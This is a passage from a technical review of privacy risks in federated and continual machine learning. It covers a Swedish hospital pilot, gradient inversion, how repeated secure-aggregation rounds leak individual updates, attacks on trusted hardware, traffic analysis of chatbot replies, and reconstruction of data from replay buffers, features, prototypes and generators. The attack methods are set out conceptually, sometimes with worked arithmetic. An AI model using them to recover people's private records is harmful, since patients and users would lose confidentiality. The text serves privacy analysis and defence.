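Uncertainty about these attacks has affected real projects. In autumn 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, were planning a joint model to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Each would train the model on its own patients' data and send the weights to a central server, which would combine them and return the result for further training. The Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, advised them on the law as part of a pilot scheme. The project used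 no real patient data at this stage.

In IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the regulator concluded that the design could disclose each provider's patient data to the other. The concern was an attack by the other provider, which would have the shared model and its own patient records. The report names two methods, neither of which is gradient inversion as described above:

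- **Membership inference:** One provider trains a second model to recognise how the shared model responds to patients it has trained on. It then tests likely patients of the other provider, and a positive result would suggest that a person has heart failure.
- **Model inversion:** The attacker invents a patient and changes the details until the shared model predicts readmission with near certainty. The report treats the result as probably a real patient. This seems doubtful, because a model that has learned general patterns can give high scores to many patients who do not exist.

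The providers estimated that an attack would take a specialist a couple of weeks and might not succeed.

Gradient inversion might also have been possible. With only two participants, a provider that knows how the server combines the weights can remove its own contribution and recover the other participant's, even if secure aggregation hides the individual uploads.

Valadi and colleagues say that the project "was not extended" because of the review, and describe the feared attack as gradient inversion. IMY is more measured in its English summary, calling the attacks possible "albeit cumbersome" and saying that its conclusion does not necessarily apply to other forms of federated learning. The law was also an obstacle, because Swedish patient data is generally secret and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. IMY suggested exploring simpler models, less overtraining and differential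 privacy. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that projects assess the risks properly.

The pilot's data was tabular, with entries such as age, sex and length of stay. An attacker cannot tell by looking whether a reconstructed row is real, which can make tables seem safer than photographs. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes this obstacle for a malicious server. The server sets the weights of several neurons to divide the possible records into thin slices, and an algebraic test shows when a slice contains exactly one record. The server can then recover that record exactly, including the value the model was learning to predict.

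This attack requires several rounds on the same data and clients that do not inspect the model they receive. Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that clients can detect this kind of tampering, so hospitals that checked would have some protection.

### What continual learning changes

Two non-exhaustive searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that tested gradient inversion on a federated continual learning system. The likely effects of continual learning on the attack have to be inferred from ordinary federated learning, and some would make the attack easier while others would make it harder.

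A new task may contain only a few classes, such as two new kinds of skin lesion, which makes it easier to infer what a client's data contains. In a similar test with traffic signs, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) simulated 120 clients that each held images from one to four classes, and used a classifier to predict each client's most common class from the gradient information the client sent. The predictions were most accurate for clients with the fewest classes. For a hospital, the most common class could be a diagnosis. However, a task with few classes puts many examples of the same class in each batch, which can make individual images harder to separate.

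Training an update on a small amount of recent data helps the attacker more clearly. The subtraction attack recovered nearly all of an ImageNet batch of 128 but less than a fifth of a batch of 256, and the leak from Swin-T almost vanished with two images. Xia and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse as a client's dataset grew from 10 to 200 images. A phone that trains on a week of messages may have very little data.

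New data may also keep gradients large. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, treat inversion as nearly impossible when gradients are close to zero, which tends to happen as a model finishes learning its data. A continually trained model keeps receiving data that it predicts badly, so its gradients may never stay near zero for long. However, the strongest results for servers that only observe updates come from networks with random weights, which a continually trained model has only at the start of training.

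The server has more chances to reconstruct a client's data when that client takes part repeatedly. Some attacks recover whole batches over several rounds, but they do not work if each phone takes part only once. A continually trained system uses the same phones again, and hospitals may take part in every round. During one task, the server could receive several updates computed on the same records. The data changes between tasks, but a phone with a replay buffer continues to train on some old records, so Ruth's messages from March could also affect the updates her phone sends in April and May. In some systems, clients also send prototypes or generators, which create additional leaks.

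### The cost of clipping and noise

A common defence is to clip each gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a set limit, and then add random noise. Clipping alone does little against inversion. If the phone halves the gradients in the earlier example, they become (0.3, 0.5) and 0.1, and the division still gives (3, 5). Clipping also has little effect on attacks that compare only gradient directions. When Xia and colleagues added clipping to a test on handwritten characters, the pixel error stayed at about 6 per cent. Clipping is useful because it limits how much any one example can contribute, so the defender can choose enough noise to hide that contribution.

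Noise changes the attacker's reconstruction. If it raises the bias gradient in the example from 0.2 to 0.25, the division gives (2.4, 4.0) instead of (3, 5). Noise also disrupts learning. Ren and Zhang measured both effects on an image classifier with a network design known to be easy to attack. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and the result of CI-Net, the strongest of their five attacks when no defence was used. A similarity score of 1 means the reconstruction is identical to the original.

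| Data and defence | Accuracy | Similarity under CI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker noise | 87.1% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger noise | 85.1% | 0.29 |
| Chest X-rays, none | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays, weaker noise | 85.2% | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays, stronger noise | 85.0% | 0.18 |

The weaker noise lowered accuracy by four to six percentage points and still let CI-Net produce close copies. The stronger noise protected the data much better, but on X-rays it raised the error rate from about 9 to 15 per cent. Discarding the smallest 90 per cent of gradient values reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less, to 89.7 per cent, but CI-Net still reached a similarity of 0.85. Huang and colleagues found that a suitable combination of defences worked better than a single one.

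Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that training still moves in the right direction. On CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy at 90.3 per cent and lowered CI-Net's similarity score to 0.24. Their proof that the method is as private as adding ordinary noise assumes a limit on how large any one example's gradient can be relative to the average gradient of the whole dataset. The guarantee weakens as that limit rises, and the record of a patient with a rare disease is the sort of example that would require a higher limit.

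## Protecting transmitted data over many training rounds

Clipping model updates and adding noise to them protects privacy but makes the model less accurate. Secure aggregation leaves the updates unaltered and shows the server only their sum over all the phones in a round, which is all that federated training needs. The sum from one round reveals little about any single phone. But a continually trained model goes through thousands of rounds, often with the same phones, and a server can learn more by comparing the sums.

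### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol Google developed for phones. Suppose three users hold the numbers 5, 8 and 3. In practice each user would hold an update with millions of numbers, and the protocol would treat each number the same way. All sums wrap around at 100, so 99 + 2 makes 1.

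Each pair of users first agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, the mask, and keeps it secret from the server. The lower-numbered user adds the mask to their value, and the other user subtracts it. For example, the masks might be 62 for users 1 and 2, 17 for users 1 and 3, and 41 for users 2 and 3.

| User | Value | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 62 + 17 | 84 |
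| 2 | 8 | 8 − 62 + 41 = −13 | 87 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 − 17 − 41 = −55 | 45 |

The server adds the messages and gets 216, which wraps around to 16, the true sum. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing more from the separate messages. User 1's message, 84, fits every starting value from 0 to 99 equally well, since the masks could have had any value.

Phones usually cannot contact each other directly, so they agree on the masks through the server, using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each phone publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key. Combining its own private key with another phone's public key gives both phones the same secret, which the server cannot feasibly work out from the public keys alone. Each phone then expands the secret into a mask the same length as the model update.

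For a keyboard, this hides who typed a word. The server can tell from the sum only that someone in the round typed "sclerosis", not that it was Ruth.

Phones also lose their connection. If user 3 disappears after agreeing on the masks, the server adds 84 and 87 and gets 71 instead of 13, because nothing cancels the masks 17 and 41. To prepare for this, each phone splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other phone. A large enough group can rebuild the key from its shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The remaining phones send the server their shares of user 3's key, and the server calculates the two masks and removes them.

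But user 3 may only have been slow. If the masked value, 45, arrives after the server has worked out the masks, the server can remove them and recover the original value, 3. Each phone therefore adds a second, personal mask and shares that out among the other phones as well. The other phones then help the server remove either the pairwise masks of a phone that dropped out or the personal mask of a phone that stayed, but never both for the same phone. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

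The simpler version of the protocol assumes an honest-but-curious server. A dishonest server could invent all the other participants and subtract their numbers from the sum, leaving Ruth's. A stronger version guards against this with an extra round of messages and a public register of the phones' identity keys. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) claims only protection against an honest-but-curious server, and only if enough phones behave honestly.

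Google also used secure aggregation less widely than its prominence in the literature suggests. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) reports training more than twenty Gboard models, only two of them with secure aggregation. For the rest, Google relied on internal controls that added up the updates immediately and gave staff no access to individual ones, but phone owners could not check this.

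### What repeated rounds reveal

Suppose now that only two of the three users take part in each round, and that their values stay the same. Users 1 and 2 take part in one round, users 2 and 3 in the next, and users 1 and 3 in the last. The server sees the sums 13, 11 and 8. Even though the masks work correctly in every round, the server can calculate each user's value from these sums. Each user has taken part twice, so adding the three sums and halving the result gives 16, the total for all three. Subtracting the sum without user 1 gives that user's value, 16 − 11 = 5. In the same way, user 2's value is 16 − 8 = 8 and user 3's is 16 − 13 = 3.

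*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same algebra works on a larger scale. Each round gives the server one equation whose unknowns are the users' updates. If the server picks a fixed share of N users at random each round, about N rounds will almost certainly give it enough independent equations to solve for every update, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the updates do not change. Real updates come close to this when a model has nearly finished learning, or when the server sends out the same model several times.

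Another experiment tested updates that do change a little. Forty users trained a small network on handwritten digits, eight at a time. After 260 rounds, the server used the next 40 sums to estimate each user's trained weights. The squared error averaged 0.17 per cent of the weights' squared length, which corresponds to an error of about 4 per cent of their length. That may be as large as the differences between users' weights, which contain the private information and are small because all the users in a round start from the same model. The experiment supports the algebra, but it does not establish that anyone could reconstruct a user's images.

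The algebra requires the server to know who took part in each round. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Disaggregation* that the server can work this out if it knows only how many times each phone trained in, for example, every ten rounds. Operators already collect such counts to check that training does not drain people's batteries. For each phone, the server searches for a pattern of participation that fits both the counts and the sums, and with enough rounds few wrong patterns fit. The attack separated the updates in simulations with up to thousands of participants. Reconstruction attacks that had often failed on sums over tens or hundreds of users then succeeded on the separated updates. The attack assumes that the server can hold the model fixed from round to round, so that each phone keeps sending roughly the same update. Any change in a phone's update counts as noise,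 and the server recovers the phone's average update.

Size protects the largest systems against this. On Google's old system, a Japanese Gboard model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, and 8.5 million phones took part overall. Three thousand sums cannot determine 8.5 million individual updates. But if a random subset of a 40-clinic network trains every week, within a year the server has the 40 equations it needs to solve for each clinic's update.

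Continual learning affects the unknowns an attacker must solve for, as well as the number of equations. New data arrives with each task, so a clinic's update in May differs from its update in March, which makes the two harder to compare. However, repeated rounds within a task and replay both reuse the same records, so parts of an update may stay stable for much longer than the new data would suggest.

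### Keeping users in fixed groups

To prevent this kind of subtraction, So and colleagues put users into fixed groups that always take part together or stay out together. Suppose there are eight users in pairs, (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8), and four users train in each round. The server can then choose any two pairs, for six possible combinations. No matter how it adds and subtracts the sums, it can't separate user 1 from user 2, and the most it can learn is their total. They also prove that any selection scheme with this guarantee has to use such groups.

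Larger groups hide each user better but are harder to assemble, because one missing phone rules out its whole group. The table below comes from a test in which 120 users trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 12 users in each round. In the uneven-data setting, each user's private images all belonged to one class. The last column applies the paper's formula, assuming each phone is unavailable 30 per cent of the time.

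| Group size | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data | Rounds lost to missing phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random, favouring users chosen least often) | 65.1% | 47.9% | Almost none |
| 3 | 64.8% | 47.2% | Almost none |
| 4 | 65.0% | 47.0% | 1% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 46.4% | 30% |
| 12 | 55.7% | 37.7% | 87% |

Groups of three or four users hardly reduce accuracy here, and groups of six reduce it by at most 1.5 points. But the subtraction attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi worked on sums over far more than six examples, so a total over six phones may still reveal a good deal about the users' data.

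The groups also have to last, but over several months people replace their phones or switch training off. If the server then forms new groups from those who remain, it can combine the old sums with the new ones, much as it did with the three users. Like several recent protocols, *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses public randomness to choose each round's participants. This should make it harder for a dishonest server to pick revealing combinations, but random selection still leaks in small populations if the updates stay stable.

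Masks and groups do not limit what an adversary can learn from the sum, which goes into a new model that the participants receive. *Beyond Weights and Gradients* (2026), a classification of the messages that federated systems exchange, recommends tracking one privacy budget over all rounds, because an adversary can compare the shared model from one round to the next.

### Google's encrypted uploads

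Google's newer Gboard system replaces the masks with encrypted uploads and trusted execution environments, so Google's servers, not the phones, compute the updates. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues raised the idea of sending raw data to such hardware, and Daly and colleagues described the working system in September 2026.

Before a phone uploads data, it checks how the data can be used. A key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware, gives the phone an encryption key and an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the training program and digital fingerprints of the software that will run it. The phone uploads its data only if it finds both the policy and the key service's software in a public log. It encrypts the data and ties it to that policy before uploading it.

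To get the decryption key later, a server must present an attestation, a report signed by its processor that identifies the software on the machine. The key service releases the key only if the report matches the policy. It also tries to stop releasing the key after it expires, but this is not guaranteed.

The system must also prevent a restarted training run from repeating earlier releases. Suppose a run releases a model with added noise every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. If the operator could restart it from round 150, the program would release later rounds a second time with fresh noise, and comparing the copies would reveal more than either copy alone. The key service therefore records the latest release and, in this example, allows a restart only from the states the program saved in rounds 200 to 205.

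Moving the computation off the phone let far more people contribute. For the Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available to the old system over 38 days, but 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

Google also compared an English model from the new system with the one already in production, testing them on 3.5 million devices each. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same. The privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215 in zCDP, a variant of differential privacy whose values can't be compared directly with those of other variants, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Google recalculated the 0.641 figure using the new model's noise method to make the comparison fair. Much of the reduction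 in the privacy budget comes from the planned schedule, which uses each phone's data fewer times. So far, the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware.

The drawback is that raw text now leaves the phone. An attacker who gets past the trusted hardware can read the sentences directly, whereas one who got past the masks of secure aggregation would still have to reconstruct them from a model update.

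In return, outsiders can check what happens on the server, which was impossible under the old system. Anyone, even without a participating phone, can read the published programs, rebuild the surrounding software from its source code and compare the fingerprints. These checks show which program runs, but somebody still has to read its code to check whether it protects anyone, because the program's author is responsible for making the results anonymous. Google can also load some settings and processing steps without publishing them, though auditors can see how the program uses them.

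### How far to trust the hardware

Users of the new system have to trust the companies that make the processors. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), which proposes using such hardware to check research results, lists Intel's and AMD's hardware, firmware and supply chains among the things that could fail. It recommends supporting both makers, so that a failure at one does not invalidate proofs from the other. Supporting both could make secrets less safe, however, because if a key service accepts reports from either maker's machines, an attacker needs to forge only one kind.

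Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 make such forgery a practical concern. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attached a device to a server's memory and extracted the secret key that an Intel machine uses in attestation. With that key, an unprotected computer can pass as a protected one. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of about $170,000. They also extracted secret keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

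The chip makers do not regard this as a flaw they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasure because AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of its protection, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The Schneier on Security blog post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware should stop. Chuang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the makers' assumption that whoever runs the data centre keeps it physically secure, when many customers use the hardware precisely to avoid trusting that operator.

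For Gboard, data centre staff are best placed to attach a device to a server's memory. The design protects Ruth against the team that runs the training jobs, and against Google if it follows its own protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. It protects her much less against an insider willing to tamper with the machines.

Some attacks do not need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a software-only attack on the first generation of AMD processors to offer SEV-SNP, one of the two protection technologies that Google's system uses. The attack lets someone who controls the host machine forge attestation reports that claim any firmware version. Google's access policies can require a minimum version, but a forged report could claim that version. A key service could avoid the problem by refusing reports from this generation of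 processors. Shen and Qin reported their findings to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD acknowledged the first flaw and published a security notice.

Failures of this kind are hard to undo because, as *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes, nobody can recall data released after a successful attestation, even if the machine's state later changes. The paper, which presents a design for computing with parties who distrust one another, also warns that the hardware encrypts data in memory but not data that a program writes to disk. In a system that collects data continually, a forged report would expose any uploads the key service could still decrypt at the time. The expiry time limits the number of those uploads.

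### What encryption in transit leaves visible

These systems all encrypt the connection between phone and server, as most websites do. Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider, cannot read the messages but can still see who is connecting to whom, when, and how much data goes each way. Zhang and colleagues report that Google's service discards phones' network addresses before adding up the updates, but observers along the route can still see those addresses.

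In some designs, the size of a message does not leak private information. A masked update has the same length whatever the user typed, because masks cancel only between lists of equal length. An encrypted upload of training text could be longer for a user who typed more, unless the phone pads every upload to a standard size.

Chatbots leak more because they send an answer in small pieces while they are still writing it. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or measured this leak in 28 language models. They trained classifiers to recognise conversations about money laundering from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, and simulated an observer who sees 10,000 other conversations for every one on that topic. For many of the models, every conversation the classifier flagged was about money laundering, and it found between 5 and 20 per cent of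 such conversations. Padding the messages, sending several words at a time and adding dummy packets each made the attack less effective, but none of them stopped it. Chats are also training data, and this leak happens before any filter can act on them. An observer with a classifier for multiple sclerosis might learn that Ruth had asked about the disease even if the company later removed every personal detail from the conversation.

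An observer can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, if someone finds a way to break the encryption. A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (1994) could break Diffie–Hellman and RSA, the public-key methods that encrypted connections have long relied on. In 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by such a computer.

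Attackers may be able to decrypt recorded traffic years later, which is a particular problem for health data because a patient may want a diagnosis kept private for life. Secure aggregation in its 2017 form is vulnerable to this because phones derive their masks from Diffie–Hellman keys. If someone broke that method, a server that had kept the public keys and masked uploads could calculate and remove the masks for each round. Google's newer system uses decryption keys that expire, but expiry would not help if an attacker could work out the key from a recorded upload. Switching to the post-quantum standards protects what phones send afterwards, but earlier recordings remain vulnerable.

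## Leakage from stored examples, features and logs

An intruder who gets into a company's storage can immediately read whatever the company keeps in usable form. Depending on the method, a continual learning system may keep every message, a few examples, only numbers computed from the examples, or nothing except the model's weights. Keeping less usually means leaking less, but several of the reduced forms reveal more than their designers assume.

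### Logs and replay buffers

Leaking a full log reveals the most because the log stores each message with its account and time. An intruder who finds Ruth's account in the log can read her forty messages about multiple sclerosis in order, without attacking the model.

A replay buffer also holds raw examples, but far fewer of them. If the keyboard company kept one sentence in 200 at random, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one of Ruth's forty was among them. Many buffers don't choose at random. Some, like iCaRL's, keep the same number of examples from every class, so people in the smallest classes are the most exposed. If a hospital kept 20 scans per diagnosis, each from a different patient, it would store scans from 0.2 per cent of the patients with a disease that 10,000 people have, and from every patient with a disease that 20 people have.

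Removing names from stored scans doesn't rule out re-identification. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) notes that chest X-rays can identify a patient through bone structure, build and the outline of the heart. Researchers measure re-identification with the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a true match above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One tool that slightly warps the X-rays lowered the AUC from 0.818 to 0.577, which is still above chance.

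Some methods alter the examples before storing them. Much of this work concerns deepfake detectors, which learn from real people's faces and need regular retraining as new forgery techniques appear. *InfoDense* (2026) stores only segments of old faces and pastes them onto new faces. It uses face-recognition software to check whether the stored samples still match the original people, and concludes that the method removes identities effectively.

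*Direct Discrepancy Replay* (2026) runs a similar test on replay images that it builds from a condensed description of how real and fake faces differ. Its membership attacks scored AUCs of 0.43 with face recognition and 0.38 with a measure of visual similarity, the lowest of the methods it compared. But an AUC below 0.5 doesn't indicate more privacy than 0.5, because an attacker who knew that the score ran backwards could reverse it and reach 0.57 and 0.62. The paper describes these measurements as proxies for privacy.

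### Turning features back into inputs

Latent replay stores a network's internal features instead of the examples. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) traces it to work by Pellegrini and colleagues in 2020, which aimed to make continual learning possible on smartphones. Their system saves the values at a middle layer and later feeds them back at the same layer, so it never processes the old images again. The layers below learn slowly so that the saved values stay valid.

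Developers often treat storing features instead of raw images as a privacy measure, but Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* that someone could reverse-engineer stored features. *IncreFA* (2026) presents a method for identifying which AI system generated an image. The method stores features in less than a hundredth of the space that raw images would need, which the paper describes as preventing data leakage, but the smaller size does not guarantee privacy.

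The usual way to do so is to train a decoder, a second network that runs the first one backwards:

1. The attacker obtains the encoder, the part of the model that turns inputs into features. Developers often start from a public encoder, and a keyboard app carries its own on every phone.
2. The attacker collects other inputs of the same kind, such as public brain scans, and runs them through the encoder. This produces pairs of inputs and features.
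3. The attacker trains the decoder to recover each input from its features.
4. The attacker feeds the stolen features into the decoder.

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), which applies the method to features of genetic sequences, writes the training objective as

L = R(x, A(M(x)))

Here x is an input, M is the encoder, A is the decoder and R measures the difference between the input and its reconstruction. An attacker can instead start from noise and adjust it until its features match the stolen ones, a search much like the one in gradient inversion. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains that this search has to begin again for every target, whereas a trained decoder reconstructs each one in a single pass. A decoder therefore suits an attacker who has stolen thousands of features. Latent replay makes the attack easier still, because the lower layers change slowly, so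 one decoder can probably invert features saved months apart.

An attacker can reconstruct more of an image from early-layer features, which keep most of its detail, than from later ones, which keep mainly what is useful for the task. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* cites an attack called FORA that reconstructed images from second-layer features with a structural similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical to the original. FORA targeted split learning, in which one party runs the early layers and sends the features to another, but a replay buffer holding features from the same depth would contain similar information.

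*An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation Techniques to Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) attacked networks that outline structures in three-dimensional medical scans. The attacker had no access to the private scans and trained a decoder on a separate set to reconstruct them. The reconstructions were blurred, but most could still be matched to the right patient's scan. Even a blurred reconstruction could therefore help someone who already has another scan of the same patient confirm that the patient was in the data.

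One defence scrambles the features with a secret key. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* does this with a calculation that an attacker can't simply reverse, but an attacker who gets the key can still recover features by searching. A continual learner needs the key whenever it replays old data, so an intruder on the training machine may find the key along with the features. The paper also cites a proof that any encoding that keeps data useful must leak some information.

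### Prototypes and how hard anyone has tried to invert them

A prototype is the average feature vector of a class, so it contains much less about any one person. *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks* (2022) acknowledges that attackers can invert network features, but argues that averaging is irreversible because many different sets of images have the same average. It also suggests that a participant with very few examples of a class could withhold that class's prototype, since an average of so few examples is unreliable anyway.

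Two studies tried to reconstruct images from prototypes and failed. One was *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (Salami, Buzzega and colleagues, 2024). In its system, each participant sends the average and spread of its features for every class, and the server draws artificial features from these distributions to retrain the model's final layer. In the first test, the attacker had the trained model and the features of a real training image, and trained a small network to turn fixed noise into an image with the same features. The result showed at most a hint of the class. In the second test, the attacker drew a feature vector from a prototype's distribution and adjusted random noise to match it, which produced only shapeless noise.

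Both attacks were weak. Neither used a decoder trained on thousands of other images to produce plausible reconstructions. The first failed even when the attacker had one image's exact features, with no averaging, so its failure is better evidence that the attack is weak than that prototypes are safe. The second targeted an artificial feature vector, so even a perfect inversion would have produced an invented image instead of a real one.

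*Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) adapted GRNN, an attack that reconstructs images from gradients, to prototypes, and it also failed. A prototype contains far fewer numbers than gradients do, so an attack built for gradients has less data to work with. In the paper's main setup, each participant also had 500 images per class, so each image contributed little to the average. Neither study rules out that a stronger attack could succeed on a prototype made from a few examples.

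Salami and colleagues measured a risk for small classes. They gave an attacker a prototype and a set of feature vectors from the same class, and asked which vectors belonged to the participant that had sent the prototype. When each prototype was computed from about 160 examples, the best AUC was 0.56, close to chance. With about 15 examples, it was 0.85, and the attack found 30 per cent of the participant's examples at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Salami and colleagues stress that it missed the other 70 per cent, but about 24 per cent of the candidates were true members, so roughly nine in ten of the examples it flagged did belong to the participant. If the participants were hospitals and the class a rare disease, the attacker could learn with some confidence where a particular patient was treated.

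Continual learning adds a simpler attack that needs no decoder. Suppose a clinic has 15 patients with a disease and sends a prototype in which one feature averages 4.00. A sixteenth patient arrives, and the new average is 4.25. The server multiplies each average by its number of patients and subtracts:

16 × 4.25 − 15 × 4.00 = 68 − 60 = 8

The new patient's value for that feature is 8, and the same calculation gives the value of every other feature. The server then has the patient's complete feature vector, which it can try to invert with a decoder. The calculation requires the patient counts, which servers often collect to weight the averages. It is exact only if the encoder stays the same between the two messages, and many current methods use a frozen encoder.

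### Why synthetic examples can be copies

Generative replay trains a generator on old data and uses its output in later training. The generator can reproduce examples from the old data, because it learns by imitating them and its ordinary training objective doesn't penalise exact copies. Developers often describe the method as private because the company can delete the originals once the generator is trained. For instance, *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (2023) includes generative replay among the twelve privacy-preserving methods it compares.

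Diffusion models, the most common image generators, can reproduce their training examples because of how they are trained. They learn to remove noise from noisy versions of those examples. Suppose there are only two examples, the numbers 2 and 10, and the model receives a noisy value of 3, with noise of typical size 1. The guess with the lowest average error is an average of 2 and 10, weighted by how likely each is to have produced a 3. That likelihood is about 26 billion times higher for 2, so the best guess is almost exactly 2. A model that perfected this objective could generate only its training examples. Real models produce new images because they fall short of it, but they come closer when they train for a long time on few examples, as often happens within a single task in continual learning.

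*RELICT-NI* (2025) found that generators of brain images can reproduce their training scans. Raters classified 90 per cent of the synthetic head CT scans as replicas of training scans, compared with 10 per cent of the synthetic MR angiograms, which are images of blood vessels. The CT replicas were nearly identical to the originals, while the angiogram replicas shared subtler features, such as where vessels branch. Software that compares whole images worked well for the CT scans but was worse at finding the angiogram replicas. A developer who uses only one kind of check could therefore miss many replicas.

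Unusual patients are again more exposed. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that the healthy anatomy in its synthetic brain images differed clearly from the training data, but that the tumours were more similar to real ones. Tumours have distinctive shapes and positions, which makes them easier to memorise. The paper concludes that its generator was not memorising, but acknowledges that the criteria for deciding this are subjective.

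Some generators seem to avoid copying their training data. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) used two face-recognition systems to search for training identities among its replay faces and found few matches. It also trained a classifier to tell replay faces from historical ones, but the classifier did little better than chance on new samples. The classifier result is weak evidence of privacy, because a generator that copied every face perfectly would pass the same test.

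Developers can train the generator with differential privacy. *DIME* (2026) did this for a face generator trained on 1,000 images, at ε = 1, 4 and 10. Five membership attacks performed close to chance at every setting. They did no better at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, probably because the test was too small to detect the remaining differences, so the results don't show how much privacy is lost by raising ε from 1 to 10.

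*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on synthetic tables, reports that membership inference against two private table generators kept improving as ε rose to 1,000, while attempts to reconstruct whole records stopped improving at a much lower ε. A small trace of a record can be enough to show that it was in the training data, but reconstructing the record requires many values that fit together, and the generator may never have stored that combination. A test that finds no reconstructed records is therefore poor evidence that nobody can tell who was in the data.

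Errors can also pass from one generator to the next. In many versions of generative replay, the new generator trains on the old one's output together with the new task's data. If that output includes a near-copy of Ruth's scan, the new generator trains on the copy, even after the hospital has deleted the original.

### A noisy summary

A system can also store a noisy summary instead of examples or a generator. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) tests a summary that records the main directions in which a task's features vary and how much they vary along each one. To replay the task, the system draws artificial feature vectors with the same pattern of variation and labels them with a saved copy of the old weights. In simulations, this reduced forgetting about as much as replaying real examples did, with average forgetting of 1.71 for the summary and 1.72 for real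 examples.

Störk then added enough noise to the summary to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. With 600 samples, the noisy summary kept a fidelity of 0.99 to the original directions, and a membership attack did no better than chance. With few samples, the summary could not be both certifiably private and useful, because one person can change it by up to 2/n, where n is the number of samples, and the noise has to grow in proportion. That limit is 0.0033 with 600 samples and 0.13 with 15, so 15 samples require forty times as much noise.

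The result comes from simulations with a fixed feature extractor, so it does not establish that the method works for a large network whose features change. It is also weak evidence that ε = 8 protects privacy in general, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The noise protects only the summary. The saved weights that provide the labels were trained on the same people's data and need separate protection.

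*Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings* (2026), which uses a similar method on text, states that its ε covers the release of the replay summaries and that a deployed system would have to add the privacy cost of the model updates. Comparing two methods by ε alone can therefore be misleading, because the values may describe protections for different things.

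### When only the weights remain

Even when a system keeps no old data in any form, an attacker can use the model's weights to reconstruct approximations of it. *BrainWash* (2023) inverted a continually trained image classifier to produce a substitute dataset for each earlier task, then used these datasets in an attack that makes the model forget. The attacker starts from noise and adjusts it until the model assigns the chosen label. To make the images more realistic, the attacker can also match the averages and variances that batch normalisation layers store from training.

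*A Data-Free Approach to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting in Federated Class Incremental Learning* (Babakniya, Fabian and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same technique to reduce forgetting. After each task, the server trains a generator from the shared model alone and sends it to the participants, who use its images for replay. The paper argues that this creates no new privacy problem because the server uses only information it already has. That is fair, but anyone with the weights could therefore build the same generator. The generated images usually resemble a class rather than a particular person, so finding an individual in the weights takes other attacks.

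### How long stored data stays

Most of these risks grow with time. The GDPR's storage-limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(e), allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, but doesn't set a number of days. For a model trained once, the purpose ends when training does. A replay buffer is harder to fit under the rule because it exists to prevent forgetting, and a model that keeps learning can always forget. A company therefore needs another basis for deciding when to delete the stored data, such as a fixed expiry date.

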